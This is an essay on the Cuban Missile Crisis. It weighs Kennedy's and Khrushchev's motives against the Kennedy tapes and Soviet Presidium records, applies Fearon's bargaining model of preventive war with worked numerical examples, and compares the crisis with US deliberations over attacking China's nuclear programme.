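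So concern for the alliance could justify restraint as well as action. The advisers had firmer grounds for worrying about Latin America and about Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire the missiles if American troops intervened in Venezuela. Edwin Martin, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, replied that the missiles could not reach Venezuela and that their importance was psychological: "we have sat back and let them do it to us". He thought this psychological effect was worse than the direct threat.

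It is less certain what Khrushchev would have inferred. He might have concluded that a president who abandoned a public warning over Cuba would also abandon a promise to defend Berlin. Or he might have judged each dispute separately, by what the Americans had at stake there and which forces they could use. The argument from credibility holds only if he would have reasoned in the first way, and the tapes show only that Kennedy expected him to.

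Kennedy and his advisers also considered how the missiles would look. Perceived power is what governments believe a country's forces can do to an opponent, and it affects how hard those governments bargain and when they give way. It can differ greatly from military power, which is what the forces can actually do, as the missile gap had already shown.

Kennedy drew this distinction loosely in the December interview. He first called the deployment an attempt to "materially change the balance of power". He then said that the Soviets had not intended to fire the missiles, because they had others at home for a nuclear war. But success, he said, "would have politically changed the balance of power". He added that it would at least have appeared to do so, "and appearances contribute to reality". On 16 October he had worried that the missiles would make the other side look "coequal with us".

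His reasoning is plausible. If Khrushchev thought the missiles had made Americans more timid, he might press harder over Berlin. Kennedy would then face a real crisis caused by a perceived shift in the balance, even though the number of American weapons able to retaliate had not changed.

But governments can correct appearances, as Gilpatric's speech had helped to do a year earlier. Kennedy's officials could have published McNamara's view that the missiles in Cuba made no difference. Instead, the government publicly implied that the missiles were overturning the balance, which made the appearance worse. After the September warnings, however, a reassuring speech would have been less convincing, because people would have wondered why Kennedy had threatened to act over something so unimportant.

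### Elections, prestige and credibility

Congressional elections were three weeks away. Senator Kenneth Keating, a New York Republican, had been claiming since 31 August that the Soviets were building missile bases in Cuba, and on 10 October he told the Senate that work had begun on at least six launch sites. McNamara doubted that the administration could keep the discovery from Congress for more than a week. Vice President Lyndon Johnson told the morning meeting that Americans were "fearful" and "insecure" and that the country was becoming divided.

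After Kennedy left the evening meeting, McNamara told the colleagues who stayed, "I don't think there is a military problem there." He called it "a domestic political problem". Robert Kennedy later recalled telling his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. By his account, the president agreed. Critics have concluded from such evidence that Kennedy risked nuclear war to protect his prestige and his party.

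The case for an electoral motive is weaker than these quotations suggest. McNamara was talking about the pledge to act, and he did not mention the vote in November. Carter told him that, for the American people, "action means military action, period". If that was a fair reading of public opinion, an air strike would have been a more obvious way to win votes than the quarantine Kennedy chose. The crisis may still have helped his party, though that would not prove he acted for that purpose. The *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 5* cites a *New York Times* headline of 8 December, "G.O.P. Finds Cuba Caused Defeats".

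Kennedy's silence about the elections does not rule out a political motive, because he and his brother were the only people in the room who knew about the tape recorder. Domestic pressure probably made inaction feel impossible and shortened the time he thought he had, but this is a weaker claim than saying he ran the risk to win seats.

Prestige is hard to separate from security, because a leader may act the same way whether he wants to avoid humiliation or to make opponents believe his next warning. Kennedy's defenders argue that credibility was itself a security interest, since an opponent who doubted a warning might test it, and a test over Berlin could have led to war. Kennedy reasoned the same way when he said that doing nothing would increase the risks.

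The reply is reasonable, but Kennedy had created much of that interest himself. By promising to act, he turned missiles that his defense secretary considered militarily unimportant into a test of his word. A government could make almost anything vital this way. The argument also includes no limit on how much danger is worth accepting to keep a promise, and the danger here included nuclear war.

McNamara proposed a way to keep Kennedy's pledge without removing the missiles already in Cuba. The United States would stop further offensive weapons at sea, watch the island continuously, and warn Khrushchev that any sign of a launch would bring a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. McNamara did not think this a perfect solution, but he said it met the "action requirement" of the pledge. He put this option forward on the first day, although Nitze recalled twenty-five years later that no one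 could logically have argued for leaving the missiles in place.

Kennedy's quarantine used the same naval measure, but he also demanded that the missiles leave. His promise to act only partly explains that demand. Taylor's remark that nobody knew how far the Soviets would go and Kennedy's fear of "more and more" missiles may also help explain it. Both men were thinking about the force Moscow might later have in Cuba, which could be much larger than the one the U-2 had photographed.

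## When a coming shift in power is a reason to risk war

Kennedy worried about "more and more" missiles because of the bargains he would have to accept once Khrushchev was stronger. Such a worry can make war look reasonable even when it would leave both sides worse off. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war harms both sides. Two governments that agree on who would probably win could divide what they are fighting over to reflect those odds and avoid the fighting. Anyone who calls a war rational must therefore explain what kept the governments from making such a deal.

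Fearon finds two convincing answers. Governments may misjudge each other because each has reason to hide its true strength or resolve, as bluffing can win better terms. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both answers to a race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the greater danger.

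### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Suppose one state is growing stronger relative to another. It does not want a war while it is still weak, so it would promise to make only modest demands later. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other state will have to give way because fighting will have become a worse option. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state may fight now, even if it expects no attack, to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if neither government is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives.

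Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

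In his model, the rising state makes a new demand in every period, and the other side either accepts it or fights. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance from the next period on. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, and δ a number between 0 and 1 for how much each state values the next period relative to the present one. The declining state does better by attacking at once if

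δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Attack becomes more attractive as the shift in power grows and less attractive as the expected losses from war grow. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present (δ close to 1), even a modest shift can make attack worthwhile.

The rising state can escape the problem by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals take some too. This was unusually simple in Cuba, because Khrushchev could ship the missiles home and American aircraft could photograph the empty sites. Russia could not have undone its growth so easily in 1914.

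Fearon describes a related problem, in which the disputed object is itself a source of military power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Taylor expressed the same suspicion when he remarked that nobody knew how far the Soviets would go in Cuba. If Kennedy accepted 24 launchers, he would find it harder to refuse a hundred more.

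### Prevention and pre-emption

Preventive action aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while pre-emption answers an attack that a government believes is imminent. Bombing unfinished launchers in Cuba would have been preventive, since the Joint Chiefs presumed that Moscow would not start a nuclear war. McNamara's proposal to answer any sign of a launch with a full nuclear strike was pre-emptive.

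Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if its rival does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize. The state will strike unless it gets at least 0.6 of the prize in peacetime. Its rival, which has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first, will strike unless it gets at least 0.5. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the whole prize. The numbers are illustrative, and Fearon doubts leaders have ever faced so extreme a case. He thinks the advantage of striking first usually makes war more likely by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

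Powell (2006) argues that preventive war and pre-emptive attack share the same basic mechanism. The difference between them still mattered to Kennedy, because a government that fears a slow loss of power has time to try something less dangerous than war, while one that expects an attack within the hour can gain nothing by waiting.

### A worked example with cheap and costly wars

The following example uses invented numbers. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods, and both value the two periods equally. One state now holds 0.8 of it and would win a war with probability 0.8. After the coming shift in power, both figures will be 0.5. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on.

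Suppose first that war reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1. If it fights today, it can expect 0.8 in each of the two periods, minus 0.1 for the war, or 1.5 in total. If it stays at peace, its rival can offer it at most everything today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will offer only enough to prevent war, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Peace therefore yields at most 1.4, so the state does better by fighting. It would accept a promise of 0.8 in both periods, worth 1.6, but it cannot rely on the rival to keep that promise.

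If war costs 5, as a nuclear war might, fighting today yields 1.6 − 5 = −3.4, which is worse than losing everything. In this example, a deliberate preventive war stops being rational once its cost exceeds 0.6, so raising the cost further does not change the result.

Yet a state that would never choose such a war may still choose to risk one. Assume that if it does nothing, it will keep 0.8 today and 0.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1.3. A limited step, such as a threat or a blockade, would preserve 0.8 in both periods but carries a probability q of war. The step is worth taking if

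1.6 − 5q > 1.3, or q < 0.06

A risk of war below 6 per cent is acceptable here, and a higher one is not.

A similar choice is central to Dale Copeland's theory in *The Origins of Major War*. He argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects to decline, and that the trend in power matters more than the balance at any one moment. Leaders who fear decline can also take a hard line that provokes a crisis, accepting some risk that it will escalate beyond their control. Copeland treats Kennedy's stand in 1962 as an attempt to prevent a short-term shift in the nuclear balance. But Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether the balance was shifting at all, and Copeland's account fits the views of Taylor and Nitze much better than those of McNamara.

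### The air strike Kennedy did not order

According to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, the Americans believed their country would become much more vulnerable within days. McNamara said at the meeting on 16 October that any air strike should come before the missiles were operational, because afterwards nobody could be sure of destroying them all before any were launched.

The case for striking early was strong. Unready missiles could not fire back, and publicly demanding their removal would give the crews time to get them ready or hide the launchers. A blockade could keep out further missiles but could not by itself remove those already on the island.

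According to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, Kennedy held back from the strike he had first wanted mainly because the Tactical Air Command, which would have carried it out, expected to destroy 90 per cent of the missiles but could not promise to get them all. The paper also cites his fear that an attack could lead to a general nuclear war, and the advantages of a blockade, which would buy time, force Khrushchev to respond and leave an air strike available for later.

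Destroying 90 per cent of the 24 launchers would still have left two or three. If the bombers had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, they had only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 24. Even one warhead on a large city could have killed more Americans than four years of fighting Germany and Japan. The Soviet Union could also have retaliated with missiles and bombers based at home, which an attack on Cuba would not have damaged.

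The example helps explain why Kennedy might prefer a less certain remedy. An air strike that was sure to succeed but carried a 10 per cent risk of war would be worth 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, less than the 1.3 from doing nothing. A blockade with an even chance of success and a 2 per cent risk of war would be worth 1.35. The risks are invented, but they illustrate how a measure that may well fail can be better than one that is sure to succeed, if the first is much less likely to start a war.

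Waiting, however, meant that more missiles would be ready to fire if the blockade failed and Kennedy had to bomb after all. Garthoff estimated that most of the launchers were ready on 27 October, so the best moment for an attack had already passed. Kennedy had let it pass in the hope that he would not need to strike.

### Kennedy's estimate of the odds

In his 1965 biography of Kennedy, Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and a member of the ExComm, wrote that Kennedy later said the chance of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him during the crisis to be between one in three and even. That is at least five times the 6 per cent limit in the example. With a one in three risk, the limited step is worth about −0.07, compared with 1.3 for doing nothing.

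The decision is hard to justify even with different numbers. A one in three risk of war is justified only if war would be no more than three times as bad as the loss the decision was meant to prevent. It is hard to believe that a nuclear war would be only three times as bad as having a few dozen missiles in Cuba.

Kennedy's decision is easier to defend if accepting the missiles also risked war. Let r be that risk. He then had to compare 1.6 − 5q with 1.3 − 5r, so confrontation was the better choice if it added less than 6 percentage points to the risk of war (q − r). Kennedy could accept a one in three chance of war now if he thought that leaving the missiles in place meant more than a 27 per cent chance of war later, perhaps over Berlin. He said on 16 October that doing nothing would increase the risks, but he put no figure on them.

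The estimate may also be a poor guide to what he thought when he chose the quarantine. He gave it after the crisis, and it may reflect the most alarming days, such as 27 October, when a Soviet unit shot down the U-2. Having come through safely, he might also have remembered the danger as greater than it was. If he did believe in those odds on 21 October, his decision depended heavily on expecting the alternative to turn out very badly.

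### Whether the shift was large enough

The missiles already in Cuba added little to the Soviet ability to disarm the United States, and even the full planned force would probably have improved Moscow's position for only two or three years. This is a serious objection to explaining the crisis by a shift in power, because a smaller shift gives a declining state less reason to fight or risk war. Suppose the declining state in the example expected its share to fall to 0.7 instead of 0.5. If war costs 0.1, its rival could offer it up to 1.6 by making concessions today, which is more than the 1.5 it would get from fighting. If war costs 5, the highest risk of war it would accept drops from 6 per cent to 2 per cent.

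The acceptable risk also depends on how long the shift lasts. If the lower share of 0.5 lasted for three periods instead of one, the acceptable risk would triple to 18 per cent. But the Americans were building ICBMs and missile submarines so quickly that they could expect their lead to recover, and over the longer term the Soviet Union was falling behind.

A supporter of the theory can answer that a temporary shift is dangerous if a confrontation is likely while it lasts, and Kennedy expected one over Berlin. He also did not know that the Soviets planned only 40 launchers. He feared a loss of bargaining power, which could have been larger than the change in surviving American weapons. Still, the shift supported by Norris's figures was probably too small to explain by itself why Kennedy risked war, so his September warning and his fear of further deployments must explain much of his decision.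 Fearon would not necessarily object, since he expects preventive motives to work together with other causes.

### Why the United States did not attack China's nuclear sites

Three months after the crisis, Kennedy was using the same language about China, which was trying to build an atomic bomb. In January 1963 Bundy told McCone that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that officials went on to explore bombing, sabotage and a joint approach with Moscow, though Bundy later dismissed the planning as mere talk.

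The options for stopping China from getting the bomb did not look promising. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs considered measures ranging from a blockade to an attack with a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called the use of overt force "unrealistic", partly because China might retaliate. In July the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev, who replied that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly so far inland without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs.

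Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then gave the idea the analysis it had lacked. He had already concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, since the United States could devastate China and China could not reply in kind. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Johnson (1964) estimated that an attack on China's nuclear sites would delay its programme by "perhaps four to five" years at best. American intelligence might have missed some sites, and China could rebuild, so Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A more lasting effect would require destroying laboratories, which photographs could not identify, and probably killing scientists.

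He recognised the argument for acting early, which was that once China had a stockpile of bombs, the United States would have to attack airfields and missile sites as well as factories. But he concluded that the Chinese capability was not important enough to justify high military risks or serious political damage.

Some officials disagreed. George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes an October 1964 Pentagon report, which predicted that the Chinese arsenal would grow quickly and that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

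On 15 September 1964, Rusk, McNamara, McCone and Bundy agreed that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked American attack. President Lyndon Johnson approved their recommendation the same day but left open joint action with Moscow. McCone (1964) noted in *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* that Rusk considered the test inevitable. On 25 September Dobrynin showed no interest in cooperating, and on 16 October China exploded its first bomb.

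China's first atomic bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. They had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, when it was already producing material for the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone, which planners had considered, would have missed the plant that supplied the uranium.

This restraint is compatible with Fearon's argument. An attack on China could not have preserved the American position for long, and Robert Johnson thought that position faced little threat. Removing the missiles from Cuba, by contrast, would eliminate the Soviet Union's new strength. But the Chinese case counts against the cruder theory that a leading power attacks whenever a rival is about to become much stronger. The United States held back in 1964 even though China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1962, could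 not strike back at American cities.

The leaders' judgement also mattered. Kennedy called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had studied its effects closely, and he probably never saw Robert Johnson's 1963 study. President Johnson was more cautious, wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam and was campaigning as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to know whether Kennedy would eventually have ordered an attack. The model shows when fear of a future shift can justify a risk, but the answer depends on how large a leader believes the shift will be.

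## What Khrushchev meant the missiles to achieve

On 30 October 1962, two days after he agreed to withdraw the missiles, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that he had sent them to save the Cuban revolution from an American attack. He added that the missiles had little military importance to the Soviet Union. If he was telling the truth, the shift in power that alarmed Taylor and Nitze was largely a side effect of protecting an ally.

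Many Western analysts thought he had other aims, and each explanation leads one to expect something different in the Soviet records.

- **Defending Cuba:** Soviet leaders should have been worried about an invasion before they decided, and they should have chosen forces that could deter or repel one.
- **Making up for nuclear inferiority cheaply:** They should have worried about their shortage of ICBMs and sent as many missiles as possible that could reach American targets.
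- **Answering the Jupiters in Turkey:** They should have sent a force of similar size, or proposed a trade early on.
- **Gaining leverage in other disputes:** They should have had a demand ready, perhaps over Berlin, for when the missiles were in place.

### The decision of May 1962

Khrushchev put the idea to the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, on 21 May 1962. His aide Vladimir Malin took shorthand notes at Presidium meetings. Thomas Blanton, introducing a volume of documents for the Cold War International History Project, calls them the nearest Soviet equivalent to Kennedy's tapes.

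Malin's notes on the proposal, available as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), fill only a few lines. The topic was "assistance to Cuba" and how to help the island "remain firm". Khrushchev proposed a joint defence treaty with Castro. He also proposed that Moscow secretly install nuclear missiles under Soviet command and then announce them. He concluded, "This will be an offensive policy."

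Malin's notes are good evidence that Khrushchev wanted to defend Cuba, because they date from May, before he had a retreat to justify. His last remark could be read as an admission that defence was a pretext, but he may only have meant that Moscow would take the initiative instead of waiting for the Americans to act. The notes don't mention a shortage of ICBMs, but they are so short that the omission proves little. Khrushchev also had to persuade his colleagues, who took two meetings over four days to approve the plan, and helping a socialist ally was an easy aim for them to endorse.

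On 24 May the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the general staff, Matvei Zakharov, submitted a detailed proposal, *Memorandum from Malinovsky and Zakharov on deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962), which included the 40 launchers in a force drawn from every branch of the military. According to *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), an article based on newly declassified Soviet documents, the force was to have about 44,000 men, along with tanks, fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft divisions. Only about 8,000 of the men belonged to the missile division. The others could have helped to resist an invasion, but they would also have protected the missiles.

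The orders to the Soviet commander in Cuba are similarly ambiguous. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), dated 8 September, told him to prevent any landing and turn the island into an "impenetrable fortress". But it gave the purpose as joint defence against aggression towards the Soviet Union as well as Cuba.

### Operation Mongoose and the fear of invasion

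Khrushchev had good reason to expect another American attack on Cuba. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy's government began Operation Mongoose, a programme of covert operations against Castro, and American officials also plotted to assassinate him. Historians saw the first Mongoose files only in January 1989. One July 1962 paper from McNamara's office included the option "Use a provocation and overthrow the Castro-Communist regime by U.S. military force."

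Blanton reports that the files undermined the accepted American view of the crisis by supporting the Soviet and Cuban claim that the missiles were a response to American aggression. McNamara told a conference in Moscow that month that he might have expected an invasion if he had been a Cuban leader.

The July paper listed invasion only as an option, and it came too late to influence Khrushchev's decision in May. The same is true of the October manoeuvres he described to Novotný, in which 20,000 Marines were to practise overthrowing a dictator code-named Ortsac (Castro spelled backwards). In May he was thinking of the Bay of Pigs, which he had come to regard as a trial run, according to Radchenko and Zubok. The Mongoose files show that his fear of an invasion was reasonable, but not how much he knew.

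Radchenko and Zubok also find that Khrushchev feared for his own position. Losing Cuba would have damaged his credibility and exposed him to charges of incompetence in Moscow. China, which was challenging his leadership of the communist world, could have exploited the defeat.

### Whether defending Cuba required long-range missiles

Khrushchev could have tried to protect Cuba without missiles that could hit Washington. In Latin American Studies' *Mikoyan talks*, someone to whom he had explained his plans later argued that six regiments of Soviet troops would have been enough, because the Americans would never have dared to attack them.

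Khrushchev could also have made a public treaty with Cuba, and he came to regret that he had not. On the evening of 22 October, as he waited for Kennedy's speech, he told the Presidium that the problem was that they had not sent everything they wanted and "did not publish the treaty", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). He considered announcing by radio that an agreement with Cuba already existed, but the next morning the Presidium unanimously decided to keep the agreement secret.

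At the same meeting he said that he did not want a war and that "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba". This is more direct evidence of a defensive aim than anything in the May notes, although by then he was already facing exposure. His first thought was to let Soviet troops use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans landed, but not the long-range missiles unless Moscow ordered it. The long-range missiles were therefore useful to Cuba mainly as a threat that might prevent an invasion.

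Moscow soon told its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons without authorisation. In *MAD, not Marx*, a study of Khrushchev's thinking about nuclear war, Craig and Radchenko (2018) argue that this order essentially negated the supposed reason for sending the missiles, to defend Cuba at all costs. Their argument would be stronger if Khrushchev had planned to fight a nuclear war for Cuba, but the missiles could have deterred an attack even if he would not have used them, provided the United States could not be sure of that.

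There is also a case that only long-range missiles would have been enough to deter an invasion. American forces 90 miles from home might have overwhelmed a few Soviet regiments, and Moscow could not easily have reinforced them. Tactical nuclear weapons would have endangered the invading troops but not the American public. A treaty would have depended on Khrushchev's willingness to fight for a distant island, which he had shown doubts about in 1960. According to the National Security Archive, he told Castro's brother Raúl that Moscow would try to prevent an intervention but did not want war, and that defending Cuba could start a big one.

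Missiles that could reach American cities would have made an invasion of Cuba much more dangerous for the United States. The Joint Chiefs and Bundy feared this on 16 October, so Khrushchev could reasonably have expected it too.

The argument that the missiles were meant to defend Cuba is less convincing for the IRBMs, because the MRBMs could already hit Washington. The IRBMs' longer range mattered more to the nuclear balance than to Cuba's safety. They were also 80 feet long, weighed 86 tonnes and required cranes, bulldozers and teams of engineers to install. Castro also saw a wider purpose. Radchenko and Zubok report that he accepted the missiles as a Cuban contribution to the whole socialist camp.

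### The shortage of ICBMs

Before Soviet records were available, most analysts, including Kahan and Long in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972), thought that Khrushchev mainly wanted to correct the strategic balance quickly. Once the missile gap was exposed, Soviet leaders began to fear that an American first strike could destroy their retaliatory force. Missiles in Cuba would also have been vulnerable, but they were cheaper than new ICBMs and would have complicated an American attack until the Soviet Union had better missiles.

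Some of this evidence dates from after Khrushchev approved the plan for Cuba, so it can't explain his decision. Kahan and Long, for example, argue that McNamara increased Soviet fears in June 1962 by announcing that the United States would aim at military targets and not cities in a nuclear war.

The argument about cost is more persuasive. In December 1959 Khrushchev had proposed cutting the armed forces by at least a million men, partly because he wanted the money for the economy. A cheap substitute for ICBMs would have suited him. History News Network also quotes a Soviet argument that the country was almost fifteen years behind in warheads, and that rockets "on America's doorstep" would do much to make up for this.

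Khrushchev did not believe he had to match the American force. Craig and Radchenko explain that he distinguished between destroying the United States completely and inflicting more damage than its leaders would accept. In February 1960 he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that his general staff put the number of ICBMs needed for complete destruction at 300. Unacceptable damage would take far fewer. He had returned from a visit to America convinced that President Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city unacceptable.

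Forty launchers in Cuba would have raised the first Soviet salvo from 42 missiles to 82, still far short of 300. If Khrushchev only wanted to be able to inflict unacceptable damage, he may not have needed the extra missiles, as long as some of his ICBMs would survive an American attack. But he may have become less confident of that after Gilpatric's speech in 1961.

As late as October 1962, Khrushchev told Novotný that a first strike could not knock out an opponent, because hidden missiles and submarines would survive to retaliate. He therefore probably did not send missiles to Cuba to win a nuclear war. He may have wanted them as insurance for his retaliatory force, or to make the Americans take Soviet power more seriously.

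### The Jupiters and the wish for equal treatment

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would give the Americans "a little of their own medicine". In the same passage he wrote that, besides protecting Cuba, they would have equalised the balance of power. Memoirs are weak evidence of what someone thought years before, but there are earlier records of the grievance.

Khrushchev compared a possible Soviet base in Cuba with the American bases in countries bordering the Soviet Union. Craig and Radchenko trace this comparison to April 1961, when he dictated comments on a letter to Kennedy. He repeated it to his colleagues on 22 October 1962. Radchenko and Zubok conclude that he expected the Americans to put up with Soviet missiles nearby, as he had put up with theirs.

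Khrushchev is much less likely to have sent the missiles to trade them for the American Jupiters in Turkey. He asked for the trade only on 27 October, after offering to withdraw in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Craig and Radchenko think a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann encouraged him to add this demand. The planned Soviet force was also much larger than the American missile force in Turkey, although the Americans also had missiles in Italy.

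There is even less evidence that Khrushchev had a particular bargain in mind. Kahan and Long suggest that success in Cuba might have prepared the way for a new move against Berlin. Malin's notes on the May proposal do not mention Berlin or any demands. He may have hoped to use the missiles in later negotiations without having decided how.

### What Khrushchev told Novotný

*Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962), which records the conversation on 30 October, gives a detailed but self-serving account of Khrushchev's motives. He was explaining a retreat to an ally and wanted to present it as a victory. Kennedy's promise not to invade counted as success if Khrushchev's aim had been to protect Cuba, but he had failed if he had wanted to correct the nuclear balance.

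He also misled Novotný about Turkey, claiming to have dropped his demand about the missiles there when Kennedy had secretly agreed to withdraw them. That same day in Washington, Robert Kennedy returned to Dobrynin a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the deal.

A document the Wilson Center released in 2025 gives some support to his account. Khrushchev (1962), in *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev [on a Letter to Fidel Castro]*, recorded his thoughts that day before dictating the letter, and described the American promise as "the goal which was set". These notes were more private than the meeting with Novotný, but he may have been rehearsing what he would tell Castro.

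Even to Novotný, Khrushchev claimed to have gained more than Cuba's safety. He said that having missiles so close had made the Americans understand, perhaps for the first time, that Soviet weapons were at least as strong as their own. He knew that the United States had far more weapons, so he seems to have cared about how strong the Soviet Union looked.

### How far the motives can be ranked

Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used the Malin notes and other restricted Soviet files to retell the crisis from Moscow's side. According to Not Even Past's summary, they present Khrushchev as a leader whose military and economic weakness made him rely on the appearance of power. Radchenko and Zubok reject the idea that he made a cold strategic calculation, and emphasise his resentment of the Americans and fear of an invasion. *Cuba*, a chapter of Radchenko's (2024) book on Soviet foreign policy,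 similarly argues that the deployment made Khrushchev feel equal to the United States and addressed his fear of losing standing among revolutionaries.

Other writers give more weight to the nuclear balance or doubt the emphasis on prestige. New Kontinent's *The Real Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* draws on newly uncovered Soviet sources but still traces the crisis to Khrushchev's decision to correct the nuclear disparity. Discussing Radchenko's book in *Book Review Roundtable* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues), Mark Pomar objects that focusing on power and prestige overlooks other key factors.

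Newly available archives have not settled what Khrushchev meant the missiles to achieve. Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021) draws on Ukrainian security-service files and, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, blames the crisis on each side's inability to understand the other. Diplomatic Courier's *Rethinking the Cuban Missile Crisis* questions how credible those files are. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes the Russian military documents declassified in 2022, but these mostly concern how the operation worked rather than why Khrushchev ordered it.

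Of Khrushchev's possible motives, the defence of Cuba has the best support in the Presidium notes, but the shortage of Soviet ICBMs better explains the number and range of the missiles. The two motives overlap, because with hundreds of ICBMs at home, Khrushchev could have threatened American cities on Cuba's behalf without shipping missiles there. Both probably mattered a great deal, and his resentment of American bases made the plan seem fair to him. A trade for the Jupiters or an advantage in the dispute over Berlin looks more like a possible bonus.

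Khrushchev settled for a promise not to invade Cuba, but this does not prove that it was all he had wanted. By 25 October he was trying above all to avoid war. "The future depends not on Cuba but on our country," he told the Presidium that day, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

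## How Khrushchev judged Kennedy's resolve

Khrushchev risked sending missiles to Cuba because he expected to get away with it. A common explanation is that he had watched Kennedy through 1961 and decided the president would give way under pressure.

Resolve is a government's willingness to run risks and accept losses rather than give way. It differs from capability, which is what the government's forces can do, and from interest, which is how much the government cares about the matter in dispute. A reputation for resolve is what other governments believe about its resolve from its past conduct. That belief can easily be wrong, because Moscow can't easily tell whether a president backed down out of timidity or because he thought the matter wasn't worth a fight.

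The familiar argument about Kennedy runs as follows.

1. In April 1961 he let the Bay of Pigs invasion fail rather than send American forces to rescue it.
2. In June Khrushchev browbeat him at their summit meeting in Vienna.
3. In August he accepted the building of the Berlin Wall.
4. Khrushchev concluded that Kennedy would also accept missiles in Cuba.

Few people dispute the first three steps, but the last is a claim about what Khrushchev thought, and there is much less evidence for it.

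### From the Bay of Pigs to the Berlin Wall

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's southern coast. Kennedy had promised publicly that American forces would not intervene, and he cancelled an air strike planned for the morning of the landing. Castro's army defeated the exiles within three days.

The CIA's secret 1964 staff study, *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, tried to reconstruct how Khrushchev interpreted this. He already believed that Soviet strength was making the United States reluctant to fight local wars, and the analysts thought he took the affair as further proof. According to Murphy's *Khrushchev pegged JFK as an easy pushover*, Khrushchev's son remembered him asking about Kennedy, "Can he really be that indecisive?", which sounds puzzled as well as contemptuous.

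Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, encouraged Kennedy to meet Khrushchev despite the Bay of Pigs fiasco. Thompson had seen Khrushchev's talks with Eisenhower in 1959 and thought they had done some good, according to the National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson Kremlinologist* (2018). The Vienna meeting, on 3 and 4 June 1961, went badly. "Worst thing in my life," Kennedy told a *New York Times* reporter, according to Becky Little. "He savaged me." Rusk thought Khrushchev's brutality had caught the president unprepared. According to the Atlantic Council, Kennedy feared that Khrushchev saw him as weak and indecisive.

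This shows only what Kennedy believed Khrushchev thought. The main source for Soviet remarks about Kennedy is Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected and whose memoir appears in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*. A Foreign Ministry official told him that Khrushchev had come away from Vienna thinking Kennedy a mere "boy" who would be vulnerable to pressure. Shevchenko also says that at the end of 1961 he heard Khrushchev tell his assistants that Kennedy "doesn't have a strong backbone" and lacked the courage to face a serious challenge. If he remembered correctly, this is the most direct support for the familiar argument, but he published his account more than twenty years later, when the outcome of the crisis was well known.

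Kennedy was on holiday when East Germany closed the border in Berlin on 13 August, and he said nothing while West Berliners grew outraged, according to Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* of a history of the episode. The CIA analysts thought Khrushchev drew the fairly narrow lesson that the United States would accept an accomplished fact if it did not grossly violate an interest Washington had precisely defined, especially when America's allies opposed strong action.

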